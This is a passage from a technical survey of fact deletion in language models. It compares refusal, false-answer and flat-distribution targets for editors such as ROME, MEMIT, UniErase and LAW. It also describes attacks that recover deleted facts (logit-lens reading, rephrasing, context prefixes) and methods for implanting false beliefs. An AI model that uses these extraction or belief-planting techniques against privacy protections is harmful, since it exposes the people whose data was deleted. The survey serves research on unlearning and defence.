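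They attribute the improvement to merging keeping the number of edits low, since ROME and MEMIT break down after too many. But the number of edits can't fully explain it, because twenty ordinary MEMIT edits, one question each, left a retained share of 0.207, while twenty merged edits left 0.705 despite deleting four times as many facts.

The paper and its appendix also don't specify which key a merged edit uses. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the last token of the subject's name, but a merged prompt of five questions has five subjects.

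Suppose it uses one subject and ignores the other four. In the ROME update, any other key k then receives the residual multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

so the edit reaches the other four subjects only as far as their keys resemble k\*. If they resembled it no more than the retained subjects do, four-fifths of the deleted facts would survive about as well as the retained ones, and the deleted share for ROME would be around 0.53. The measured share was 0.045. Either the deleted questions resemble each other much more than they resemble the retained ones, or the edit uses some other key.

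It might use an average of the five keys, k̄. Take C as the identity and let the five keys be perpendicular and of length one. The multiplier is then exactly 1 for each of them, so every subject receives the full residual v\* − Wk̄, and the new output for subject i is

$$\hat W k_i = v^* + (Wk_i - W\bar{k})$$

The first part is the refusal. The part in brackets is the difference between this subject's old value and the group average, which probably includes the fact itself. Such an edit would make the model decline all five questions while leaving much of the old information in the output of W. Which of these happened matters to anyone who wants to use merging for deletion, and a logit-lens reading of the merged models would help determine it.

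### A token that stands for "I don't know"

A refusal is several words long, so stage one has to find a single vector at the subject's last token that makes a whole sentence likely. UniErase (2025) reduces the target to one token by teaching the model a new token, u, that leads into a refusal.

The method first adds u to the vocabulary and trains only its vector e, with every other weight frozen. It minimises

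$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\,(a + u \mid q + u)\right]$$

where q is a question to forget, a is a sentence such as "I do not know", and the plus sign joins pieces of text. After this training, the model produces a refusal whenever u follows one of the questions. The loss also trains the model to produce u itself, which the later edit requires. The same vector serves as u's entry in the input and output matrices. When the researchers trained two separate vectors instead, the model overfitted and put u into 99% of its answers to unrelated questions before any edit. With the shared vector, this never happened. Further training makes u work inside a chat format and after small random changes to the weights.

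At this point the model still answers the questions normally, because nothing makes it produce u. To make it do so, the researchers used a closed-form edit, a version of AlphaEdit, on five layers, with u as the replacement target for every question. The edited model starts its answer with u, which then triggers the refusal. This has the same form as the single-token edit in the previous section, except that the token now has a meaning.

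In the main test, UniErase deleted 400 facts about invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget efficacy, an average of several measures of how far the answers depart from the true ones, rose from 10.95 to 79.43. The score on retained authors fell from 86.34 to 82.32. The model kept 98.7% of its original score, averaged over the retained facts and four general tests, including mathematics and coding. The gradient-based method that best kept other knowledge scored 58.42 on forgetting and 78.03 on retained authors. Another method matched UniErase on forgetting, but the edited model scored zero on retained authors and declined every problem in the mathematics test. UniErase took about 12 seconds to delete a single fact, while the other methods took nearly three minutes.

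The results for real people are more mixed. After UniErase deleted 400 facts about people with Wikipedia pages, forget efficacy rose from 32.93 to 85.60, but the score on retained people fell from 63.47 to 46.41. This loss is hard to see in the headline figure of 94.6% of ability kept, which averages the result for retained people with results from four general tests that barely changed.

These tests compared UniErase only with fine-tuning methods. Without a run in which AlphaEdit writes a plain "I don't know", nobody can tell how much the learned token contributes and how much comes from AlphaEdit. The researchers also mention as a weakness that the refusals are generic and ignore the question, which Li and colleagues' tailored refusals were meant to fix. Another weakness they mention is that the questions lead to u less reliably as one edit covers more facts.

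### What the model says and what it stores

Critics object that refusal targets change the model's output but leave the fact stored. Chat models already decline questions they could answer, such as how to make weapons, so a refusal is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen in an edit. Let the first coordinate of the value stand for "Seattle" and the second for declining to answer. The old value was (2, 0). Stage one rewards any new value that makes the refusal likely, such as (2, 3). The model now declines, but the first coordinate is still 2 because the loss has no term that shrinks it, so the logit lens could still find "Seattle". ZeroUnlearn's projector would rule out (2, 3), but neither Li and colleagues nor UniErase uses such a constraint.

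The worry is realistic, since models edited to say "I don't know" leaked more deleted answers than models edited to say "dummy" in Patil and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' measurements don't resolve it. Their definition of forgetting requires irreversible removal, which the participants could not judge because they saw only the models' answers. The study also reports the probability of the true answer, but this measure is too erratic to support either side. On deleted facts it was 0.35 after both AlphaEdit and GRACE, an editor that had forgotten very little, while the broken MEMIT model scored 0.82 despite producing almost none of the true answers.

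Defenders can answer that Li and colleagues define unlearning by the model's outputs. If the model declines the question however it is worded, the person whose address it once gave out has what they asked for. AlphaEdit's results on reworded questions give this some support, at least on Llama-2. Defenders can add that the objection applies to substitute answers too, since an edit towards "Paris" could also leave the Seattle coordinate at 2.

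This defence works best for a model that people can reach only through a chat window. Someone who has the weights can read the middle layers, and UniErase may give them an even easier way to recover the fact. Its edit makes u the first token of the answer, so an attacker could block u and see which token the model produces instead. The published tests of UniErase don't include this attack.

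## The case for a false answer

If an edit replaces the Space Needle's location with "Paris", the model's reply looks like any other, with no stray token or refusal to hint at the deletion. A false answer is also the standard target for these editing methods, so researchers have tested it most.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on falsehoods because earlier benchmarks often used new answers to which the model already assigned high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. CounterFact's false objects mostly start out less probable than the true ones. Each comes from another fact with the same relation, so a city replaces a city, and a relation has about 60 objects to choose from. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of records. After ROME, it did so in nearly all of them, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts.

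The same recipe could supply false answers for a deletion list, since a script can draw another object with the same relation. The model can also write them. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes AltPO, a gradient-based method that prompts the model for plausible alternatives to each answer. The paper argues that a stock "I don't know" doesn't address the question and differs too much from the model's original answers. It hypothesises that a plausible alternative resembles what a model never trained on the fact would produce. Li and colleagues expect such a model to decline to answer, but Hossain and Kagal's reference model appears to guess, which favours AltPO's hypothesis.

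### What the false answer gives away

Another argument for false answers is deniability. Suppose an attacker knows that someone edited the model, but not which facts were changed. If true and false answers look alike, the attacker can't tell whether "Paris" is the original answer or a replacement, and knowing that the model once contained the true answer helps little.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) offers a strict test for this. Let Y be the true answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after the deletion. The deletion has fully removed the information if and only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

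$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

In words, a different true answer would not have led to predictably different weights.

A false answer narrowly fails this test even if the edit leaves no other trace, because the one answer it names can't be the true one. Take n equally likely answers, and let the editor pick the false one at random from the n − 1 that are wrong. An attacker who knows that this fact was a target then learns

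$$\log_2 n - \log_2 (n-1) \text{ bits}$$

A false answer leaks some information, because an attacker who knows it is false can rule it out. With 60 possible cities, ruling out one reveals only 0.024 of the 5.9 bits needed to identify the true city. With two possible answers, such as whether a person has a criminal record, it reveals the whole bit, because the other answer must be true. To eliminate the leak, the editor would have to draw at random from all n possible answers, including the true one, and accept that on average one deletion in n would leave the fact unchanged.

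This calculation covers only the visible answer. Deniability also requires that the model answer follow-up questions consistently with the false fact, and that the false fact look like a true one inside the model. Training on false documents is more likely to achieve this than editing one fact, because fine-tuning on thousands of articles that all state the false version also changes the surrounding facts. A ROME edit changes the value for one subject, and Meng and colleagues point out that it works in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model can still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with the Space Needle.

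Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted models to believe false claims, not to forget true ones, but deniability depends on the same properties. They wrote a detailed story around each of 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to a wrong law of gravity. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents based on the story, mixed with ordinary web text. For another version, they split the story into single-sentence edits and applied AlphaEdit.

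The document-trained models used most of the false claims in their reasoning and defended them when challenged. The AlphaEdit models often learned one part of a story without the rest. One test used a prompt that any user could type, which told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked what it actually believed. The document-trained models mostly kept to the false claim, while the AlphaEdit models gave it up.

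Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of a smaller Llama model to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods. It caught most of the falsehoods. The ones it missed were among the most plausible claims implanted by training on documents: all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Only those three are relevant to deletion, because the model had never learned the truth about the later events.

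So a plausible falsehood may provide deniability if the model is trained on tens of thousands of documents that support it, but there is little evidence that a closed-form edit can do the same. Training on documents doesn't guarantee deniability either. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* tested a simple version of training on false facts, and it failed to remove facts that models had learned in their original training.

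### Wrong answers about real people

The objection that Patil and colleagues raised against wrong answers is most serious when the fact concerns a person. A made-up home address may be somebody else's, and a made-up illness or conviction can do more harm than the true fact did. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also weighs against false answers, because it requires personal data to be accurate and requires reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate data. How this applies to a model's weights and outputs is a legal question, but someone who asks a company to delete their employer's name is unlikely to want a false one in its place.

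A false answer can also lead the model to make other false statements. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it credited him with inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count the Loch Lomond sentence as a success because the model connected the new fact to related facts, but when the goal is deletion, the sentence is another unwanted falsehood.

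The AltPO paper acknowledges that a model which confidently repeats one alternative spreads misinformation. AltPO therefore samples several alternatives for each question and trains on all of them, so that the model assigns less probability to any one. An editor could do the same by having stage one raise the probability of several wrong objects at once, which moves the edit towards a flat target.

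Personal data also allows a compromise between a false answer and an empty one. Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, used a modified MEMIT update to replace email addresses in GPT-J with an anonymous value of the same type. A follow-up by Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), *Private Memorization Editing*, replaces an email address with "mail@domain.com" and a phone number with "phone_number". A reader can see what kind of information belongs there and is unlikely to mistake the placeholder for the person's real address.

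The placeholder did not stop the leaks in the first study. Venditti and colleagues attacked the model with the 200 tokens that came before each address in its training data. The original GPT-J completed 537 addresses correctly, and the edited one still completed 325. They report that the edit protected 60.52% of the leaked addresses in this test, but 60.52% is 325 out of 537, the share that still leaked. Plain MEMIT left 368 addresses leaking with the same prompt and placeholder, so this result compares editors and doesn't show whether a placeholder works better than a false address.

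The prompts used for editing may explain part of the leak. Venditti and colleagues edited prompts such as "The mail address of John Smith is", but the attack supplied a passage from an old email, which can elicit the address without that wording. Ruzzetti and colleagues take their keys from the memorised passages and report that this reduced the success of some attacks to zero.

### Covering a fact or removing it

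Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, object that wrong answers add knowledge instead of removing it. Training on them moves probability from the true answer to a few distractors, but the link to the true answer remains. A question that rules out the distractors can then elicit the true answer.

The evidence comes from a gradient-based method that trains a model on passages about other people, with the name of the person to forget swapped in. On open questions about ten people, the overlap between Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the true ones fell from 53.0 to 21.0. But on multiple-choice questions with five options, the model chose the true answer 36.7% of the time, down from 74.3% before training but well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 71.8% after training.

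An attacker would learn nothing from asking the trained model yes–no questions. It confirmed every true answer, which looks bad for the method, but it also confirmed every false answer about the same people.

Closed-form edits can also bring the old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, a paper from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), wrote false answers into three models and then put a short text in front of each prompt. They used three kinds of text:

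- a summary of the Wikipedia article on the original answer
- the original answer, repeated several times
- a question that contains the whole original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The table shows how often, in per cent, the edited model went back to the original answer on CounterFact facts. Each cell gives the figures for the three kinds of text in the order above. PMET is closely related to MEMIT.

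| Editor | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 / 62 / 38 | 56 / 53 / 64 | 60 / 49 / 68 |
| MEMIT | 53 / 40 / 37 | 35 / 31 / 37 | 74 / 79 / 66 |
| PMET | 70 / 67 / 39 | 48 / 47 / 43 | 76 / 74 / 65 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 / 68 / 35 | 54 / 48 / 41 | 73 / 68 / 55 |

The same editors did almost perfectly on the ordinary test of an edit, which is whether the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit passed in every case, and PMET passed in at least 94.9% of cases.

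Xie and colleagues kept only facts that had already reverted under ROME, MEMIT or a third editor, MEND, so the rates in the table don't apply to facts in general. AlphaEdit and PMET weren't used to select the facts, but facts edited with them still reverted often, so the weakness isn't limited to the three editors used for selection.

A bigger limitation for deletion is that all three texts contain the original answer. Failing on such texts is serious when the purpose is to correct a fact, because users do mention outdated answers in their prompts. But an attacker trying to recover a deleted fact doesn't have the answer to put in. They could try each of 60 cities in turn, but that only works if the true city draws the model back more strongly than the wrong ones do.

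The three attacks don't test this. A model that reads "Apple" ten times and then completes "Tim Cook is employed by" with "Apple" may be copying the word from the prompt. Xie and colleagues traced the reversion to certain attention heads in the later layers, which carry the original answer to the end of the prompt. When they switched off the most active of these heads in Llama 3 after ROME edits, the probability of the original answer fell from 57% to 36%. But heads that copy from the prompt would show the same pattern.

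A smaller experiment in the same paper gives some support for a stored trace. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget facts. They then searched for strings of tokens that made the model answer anyway, and again found late attention heads carrying the old answer. Such a string need not contain the answer, so copying is a less obvious explanation. However, they analysed only the 50 cases in which the search succeeded, and none of those models had learned a false answer.

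Anyone planning to delete facts this way could run the missing control by testing wrong cities in the prefix as well as the true one. If the model reverts only for the true city, an attacker can confirm a correct guess, and the false answer no longer provides deniability. An attacker who has the weights may not need to guess, since Patil and colleagues' logit-lens attacks recovered nearly every CounterFact answer that an edit had replaced with a false one.

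## The case for a flat distribution or no target at all

Sun and colleagues object that false answers add knowledge instead of removing it, and Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the end-of-text token. Both groups argue that deletion should only remove knowledge, and both designed training objectives without a replacement answer.

### Three losses that name no answer

Patil and colleagues tested three such objectives with ROME and MEMIT. Each one replaces the part of the stage-one loss that makes the target probable. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer o after the prompt p:

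$$L_{\text{erase}}(z) = P_z(o \mid p)$$

The other two also act on the middle layers, where the logit lens often finds a deleted answer. Let S be a set of layers and $D^{(\ell)}$ the logit-lens distribution at layer ℓ. The head-projection loss pushes the answer out of the k most probable words at each of these layers:

$$L_{\text{head}}(z) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\max\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{o} - D^{(\ell)}_{(k)} + m\right)$$

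Here $D_o$ is the probability of the answer, $D_{(k)}$ is that of the $k$-th most probable word, and $m$ is a margin. A layer stops contributing once the answer is less probable than the $k$-th word by at least $m$.

The maximum-entropy loss doesn't mention the answer at all. It spreads the probability at each layer over the whole vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(z) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

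For GPT-J, Patil and colleagues took S to be layers 8, 9, and 16 through 28. ROME edits layer 6, so the trial vector z can influence all of these layers.

A vocabulary of four words is enough to show how the losses differ. The table gives the probabilities before the edit and then, for each loss, one outcome that minimizes it. The margin loss uses k = 2 and m = 0.05.

| Word | Before | Fact erasure | Head projection | Maximum entropy |
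|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle (true) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Portland | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Chicago | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Boston | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Fact erasure depends only on Seattle's probability, so the runner-up can take most of what Seattle loses. In this example, the other words keep their old proportions and Portland ends up with 60%, but Portland at 100% would score just as well. The head-projection loss rules out that extreme, because at least two words must beat Seattle by the margin, but it still allows a clear favourite. It also allows Seattle to keep 20%, so anyone who sampled the model a few times would probably see the true answer.

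Entropy is highest only when every word is equally likely. Seattle keeps a quarter of the probability only because this vocabulary has four words. In GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000, each word would get roughly 0.002%.

In the ROME tests on CounterFact, the true answer lost 99.7% of its probability under each of the three losses. That figure doesn't show whether a runner-up replaced the true answer. It also doesn't cover the middle layers, where the maximum-entropy loss made ROME's deletions much harder to undo with the logit lens.

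### An edit with no target still writes a value

With any of these losses, stage one still produces a vector that the edit writes into the matrix, so the claim that these edits only remove knowledge can't be literally true of the weights.

In the earlier examples, the old value was (2, 0), with the first coordinate standing for "Seattle". A residual of (−2, 0) removes that component. But fact erasure rewards any further fall in Seattle's probability, so stage one might end at a residual of (−4, 0). The matrix would then hold a value of (−2, 0), which points away from Seattle and so still contains information about the fact. Maximum entropy can also produce a value that depends on the deleted answer. If other layers still favour Seattle, a flat output requires a value that cancels their contribution, perhaps (−1, 0).

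ROME limits the overshoot because stage one is short and caps the size of the change. Gradient-based unlearning often lacks such limits. Many of its methods minimise the logarithm of the true answer's probability, which falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, blame this for unstable training and broken models. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a loss based on it has a stopping point.

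The choice of editor also matters. Patil and colleagues tried these losses with constrained fine-tuning, which trains the same matrix as ROME by gradient descent and limits how much each weight can change. Fact erasure still removed 95.9% of the true answer's probability in GPT-J, but the head-projection loss removed only 0.17% and maximum entropy removed none of it. They don't explain the failure. Perhaps the settings that suited fact erasure were too weak for the other two losses, or the gradients were too small. Entesari and colleagues replace entropy with a loss on the raw word scores partly because the gradient of entropy can vanish.

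### Large Scale Knowledge Washing

LAW (Large Scale Washing), which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, skips stage one and works on the weight matrix directly.

Ideally, they would refit W to every stored pair except the unwanted ones. Write K_w and V_w for the keys and values of the forget set, and K and V for all the keys and values. The error on the pairs to keep is then the total error minus the error on the forget set, which suggests this objective for the update Δ:

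$$\min_\Delta\; \|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 - \gamma\,\|(W+\Delta)K_w - V_w\|^2$$

With γ = 1 this is exactly the refit, which needs the lost training values V and V_w. V drops out of the first term, because W already fits the stored pairs as well as possible, and what remains is ‖ΔK‖² plus a constant. V_w doesn't drop out, so Wang and colleagues replace it with WK_w, the values that the matrix returns today. The objective becomes

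$$\min_\Delta\; \|\Delta K\|^2 - \gamma\,\|\Delta K_w\|^2$$

In words, the update should disturb the outputs for the deleted keys a lot and the outputs for all keys only a little.

No value of γ makes this work as it stands. If γ is small, the best update is zero and the facts stay. If γ is large enough for any other update to win, then doubling that update makes the objective four times as negative, and the best update is infinitely large. Wang and colleagues say only that the trade-off may be hard to achieve, and they turn the first term into a limit:

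$$\max_\Delta\; \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

LAW solves this by iterative optimisation, so it isn't a closed-form edit. It starts from MEMIT's end-of-text update and sets β to 1.1 times the disturbance that update causes. It edits several layers in turn, and before each one it checks which facts the model can still answer and works only on those.

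### Why the starting point matters so much

Wang and colleagues also tried a random start on GPT-2 XL, with β fixed at 0.2. The edited model still gave the correct answer for 91.6% of the CounterFact facts it had answered correctly before the edit. With the MEMIT start and the same β, the figure was 12.6%. They suggest that the optimization from the random start got stuck at a poor local optimum.

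The mathematics points to another explanation. This problem has the same structure as finding a principal component, so it has no local optimum worse than the best one. It even has an exact solution. Each row of Δ earns the most disturbance for its cost when it lies along the direction q that maximises

$$\frac{q^TK_wK_w^Tq}{q^TKK^Tq}$$

so the best update puts every row along q. As a deletion this would be useless, since a fact whose key has no component along q would survive untouched.

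The objective also doesn't depend on the direction in which the outputs move. In the toy example, moving the old value from (2, 0) to (0, 0) removes the Seattle component and scores 4. Moving it to (5, 0) increases the model's confidence in Seattle and scores 9. The end-of-text edit gives LAW a useful starting direction, and the optimisation probably works because it stops long before the true optimum. If so, much of LAW's success comes from using end-of-text, an empty target.

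### How many facts LAW removes

Wang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the true answer appeared in the next ten tokens the model generated. GPT-J met this criterion for 5,702 of the 20,877 CounterFact facts and 40,182 of the 332,036 Wikipedia facts. The table shows the percentage of known facts for which GPT-J still gave the true answer after each edit. The reasoning score averages three tests: predicting the last word of a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a story, and answering school science questions.

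| GPT-J | CounterFact, still answered | CounterFact, reasoning | Wikipedia, still answered | Wikipedia, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 65.6 | 100 | 65.6 |
| MEMIT, end-of-text | 20.6 | 65.0 | 25.4 | 64.4 |
| LAW | 3.1 | 63.9 | 13.9 | 63.2 |

LAW deletes more than MEMIT on both sets and reduces reasoning ability slightly more. After LAW's edits, the model still answered about 5,600 of the Wikipedia facts.

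Some of these numbers are uncertain. For LAW on CounterFact, the appendix gives 8.6% instead of 3.1%, with identical reasoning scores. The gap matters more on zsRE. The main text reports that LAW left no facts, while the appendix reports 4.5%, close to MEMIT's 5.5%. After the Wikipedia deletion, the main text gives LAW a reasoning score of 63.9, but the three scores in the appendix average 63.2, which matches the table.

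MEMIT may also have been at a disadvantage. For both of the GPT-J deletions in the table, Wang and colleagues set the constant that protects old facts to 100,000 instead of the typical 15,000, to preserve reasoning. A larger constant makes MEMIT fall further short of the value it should write, so it deletes less. LAW then starts from this weaker edit and is allowed to disturb the model 10% more. A fairer comparison would run MEMIT at several values of the constant and measure which method deletes more at the same reasoning score. Enlarging the MEMIT update by 5% would use the same allowance, and would show whether LAW's optimisation adds anything beyond a larger update.

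LAW also takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", instead of the subject's last token. It therefore disturbs the model at the position where it predicts the answer, in addition to MEMIT's change at the subject. Part of LAW's lead could come from editing in two places.

The edited models don't behave as if their answer distributions were flat. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model edited with LAW answered "Denmark" to a citizenship question whose true answer was Norway. In another, it answered "None". The "Denmark" answer looks just like the result of a false-answer edit, except that nobody chose the false answer. Wang and colleagues leave such invented answers for later instruction tuning to fix.

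### Flattening multiple-choice answers

Sun and colleagues proposed their own method alongside their criticism of false answers. DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions) trains a model until it has no preference among the options in questions about a person. For each question X_i it minimises the divergence between the model's distribution over the option letters and a flat one, $\hat P$. With C options, this is the same as maximising entropy over the letters:

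$$D_{KL}\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid X_i)\,\|\,\hat P\right) = \log C - H\left(P_\theta(\cdot \mid X_i)\right)$$

A second term keeps the model's original distribution on questions about 100 celebrities, so that it doesn't learn to be undecided about everyone.

Sun and colleagues have a language model write 20 passages about the person and turn them into 300 to 400 questions. Nobody has to mark the correct options, because the training flattens whatever preference the model has. This is useful for private data, since whoever runs the deletion doesn't need to know it. The training uses gradient descent on small added matrices (LoRA) and takes about 15 minutes when the deletion covers two people.

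On open questions about the deleted people, Llama-3.1-8B then declined to answer 92.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 88.2% of the time. Llama declined only 9.2% of the time after training on swapped names, the method from the previous section. None of DF-MCQ's training examples contains a refusal. Sun and colleagues argue that a well-trained chat model declines when it is uncertain, so removing its certainty is enough. This would give users the sentence that Li and colleagues want without writing it into the model. But Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person, so the high refusal rate is partly a result of tuning. GPT-J had no chat training, so it would have no learned tendency to decline when uncertain.

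### What the probing test can settle

Sun and colleagues define a forgotten fact by the model's uncertainty. In their notation, D is the training data, F is the fact, X and R are its subject and relation, and Y stands for the possible objects:

$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\, D \setminus F)$$

After the edit, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as a model trained on everything except the deleted fact. If it still prefers the truth when a question offers it as an option, then writing in a false answer has only hidden the fact, which some researchers call obfuscation. Researchers can therefore test whether the edit removed knowledge or only added some, without inspecting the model's internals.

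On multiple-choice questions with five options, DF-MCQ's model picked the true answer 18.9% of the time, about as often as chance, and the entropy of its answer distribution was at the maximum. But DF-MCQ trains the model to give every option equal probability on questions of this form, so the result mostly shows that the training carried over to new questions.

Yes–no questions are a harder test because the model never trained on them. It usually declined to answer, so Sun and colleagues instructed it to say yes or no. It then confirmed the true answer 77.6% of the time, but it also confirmed false answers 58% of the time in one set and 66% in another. When Sun and colleagues drew up new sets of false answers based on the wrong options in DF-MCQ's own training questions, it confirmed 75% and 69%. The high rate for true answers therefore does not by itself show that the deletion failed. True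 answers may retain a small advantage, but 23 questions about them are too few to tell. Sun and colleagues attribute what remains to ordinary clues, such as a name that suggests a nationality.

The test is limited evidence of deletion. It covers only outputs, so a model could pass it with the fact still readable in its middle layers. The comparison also changes the training method, not just the target. Sun and colleagues concede there is no clear boundary between hiding and removing a fact. Enough different false answers would also flatten the distribution, although no one could write enough of them for an open question.

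### How flat is ignorance?

If a name suggests a nationality, a model that never learned the fact should still give some countries higher probability than others. Sun and colleagues' definition requires that level of uncertainty, but they train the model towards a completely even choice. The gap is much wider for Patil and colleagues' maximum-entropy loss, which applies to every word in the vocabulary. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model with no information about the Space Needle will still predict a city, whereas a flat distribution makes "of" or a closing bracket as likely as "Chicago".

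Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how uncertain a model's predictions are when it lacks the relevant fact. They wrote 50 questions about invented facts and compared the model's predictions at the start of each answer with those for 50 questions about real facts.

| | Real facts | Invented facts | Fully flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.42 | 3.96 | about 11.8 |
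| Probability of the top word | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.000008 |
| Probability of the top five words together | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.00004 |

An entropy of 3.96 is equivalent to an even choice among about 52 words, while this model's vocabulary has about 128,000. So the distribution is flatter when the model doesn't know a fact, but its entropy is only about a third of the maximum, and one guess is still more likely than any other.

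Aiming for complete flatness may also do harm. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) pull the scores of the 5,000 most probable words towards a common value and leave the rest of the vocabulary alone. They found that a value based on a uniform distribution was too strict and that the model's average score worked better. They also used a statistical test to compare each method's answers about invented authors with those of a model that never trained on them. Entesari and colleagues' fully flattening method clearly failed this test on Llama-2 (p = 0.002) but passed on Llama-3.1 (p = 0.52). The methods differ in more than their targets, so this is weak evidence against full flatness.

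Xu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the target. Their method uses reinforcement learning to penalise words that give away the answer and to reward refusals. They ran it with and without an extra term that raises entropy where the answer would begin. The term cut the overlap with the true answers from 27.7 to 24.0 with one training algorithm and from 25.6 to 22.1 with another. It also lowered the score on neighbouring facts, by 2.3 and 5.1 points respectively. Flattening therefore seems to add some forgetting even when the model is already learning to refuse, though their method is not a closed-form edit.

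One remedy is to stop early. *BLADE* (2026) uses an entropy loss that falls to zero once a prediction reaches a set fraction τ of the maximum:

$$\max\left(0,\; \tau H_{\max} - H\right)$$

Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest a τ of about one third for a model that should look ignorant. The right value would vary with the question, since fewer answers are plausible for a person's native language than for their employer.

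*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that nobody can predict what a model retrained without the fact would answer, and that it might well make something up. On that view, its guesses are a poor standard for a deletion to imitate, and maximum entropy is at least a definite one. This is reasonable when the aim is to give nothing away, but a random word is still not a good answer for a user.

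A compromise would be to flatten the distribution only over plausible answers, as DF-MCQ does with its multiple-choice options. Stage one of ROME could maximise entropy over CounterFact's 60 or so cities while keeping other words improbable. The model would still name a city, but each city would be about equally likely. Patil and colleagues flattened the distribution over the whole vocabulary, and the studies that flattened it over a smaller set of words trained the model by gradient descent, so it is unknown how well a closed-form edit would work with this target.

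## Which target leaves the deleted answer recoverable

Patil and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much the replacement target affects an attacker's chance of recovering a deleted answer. They kept the editor fixed and changed only what the edit writes. Their preprint appeared in 2023, and the version published at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations has the same attack rates. The models they tested (GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 XL) are now old and small.

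### Twenty guesses

Patil and colleagues count a deletion as failed if the true answer is among B candidates that an attacker extracts from the model. For N deleted facts, where $y_i$ is the true answer to question i and $C_i$ is the attacker's list of candidates, the leakage is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

The main results use B = 20. The attacker gets this many guesses because a thief can often try more than one password, and a harasser can write to several possible email addresses at once. Someone who asked for their phone number to be removed would also object if it still turned up in a list of ten.

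They built the lists in three ways:

- The *head projection attack* applies the logit lens to five layers of GPT-J (17 to 21) and takes the four most probable words at each.
- The *probability delta attack* also uses the logit lens, but takes the words whose probability rises most from one layer to the next. If "Seattle" jumps from 1% to 9% and then falls back, it may never rank among the top four words, but the jump puts it on the list.
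- The *rephrasing attack* needs no access to the weights. A paraphrasing model rewrites the prompt in four ways, and the attacker samples five answers to each version.

The researchers tuned the attacks on 100 separate facts. For GPT-J, they then tested 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, deleting one fact at a time. Every answer was a single token that GPT-J gave correctly before the edit.

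### What the attacks recover from GPT-J

The table shows the percentage of CounterFact answers that each attack recovered after a ROME edit.

| Replacement target | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| "I don't know" | 54.9 | 55.9 | 32.8 |
| "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Fact erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Head-projection loss | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
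| Maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Failed edit, model unchanged | 99.3 | 96.9 | 75.8 |

The last row comes from the constrained fine-tuning run in which maximum entropy had no effect, so it shows what the attacks find when nothing has been deleted. Compared with that baseline, a false answer hides nothing from an attacker who can read the hidden layers. "I don't know" and "dummy" hide some of the answers, and maximum entropy hides nearly all of them.

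The head-projection loss keeps the true answer out of the most probable words, which are the ones the head projection attack checks. The probability delta attack checks for sudden rises in probability instead, and recovers almost five times as many answers. Maximum entropy resists both attacks.

That success partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They applied both hidden-layer losses to every layer that the attacks read, plus the later ones. In GPT-J, this leaves out layers 10 to 15, and they report no attack on those layers. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably try them first.

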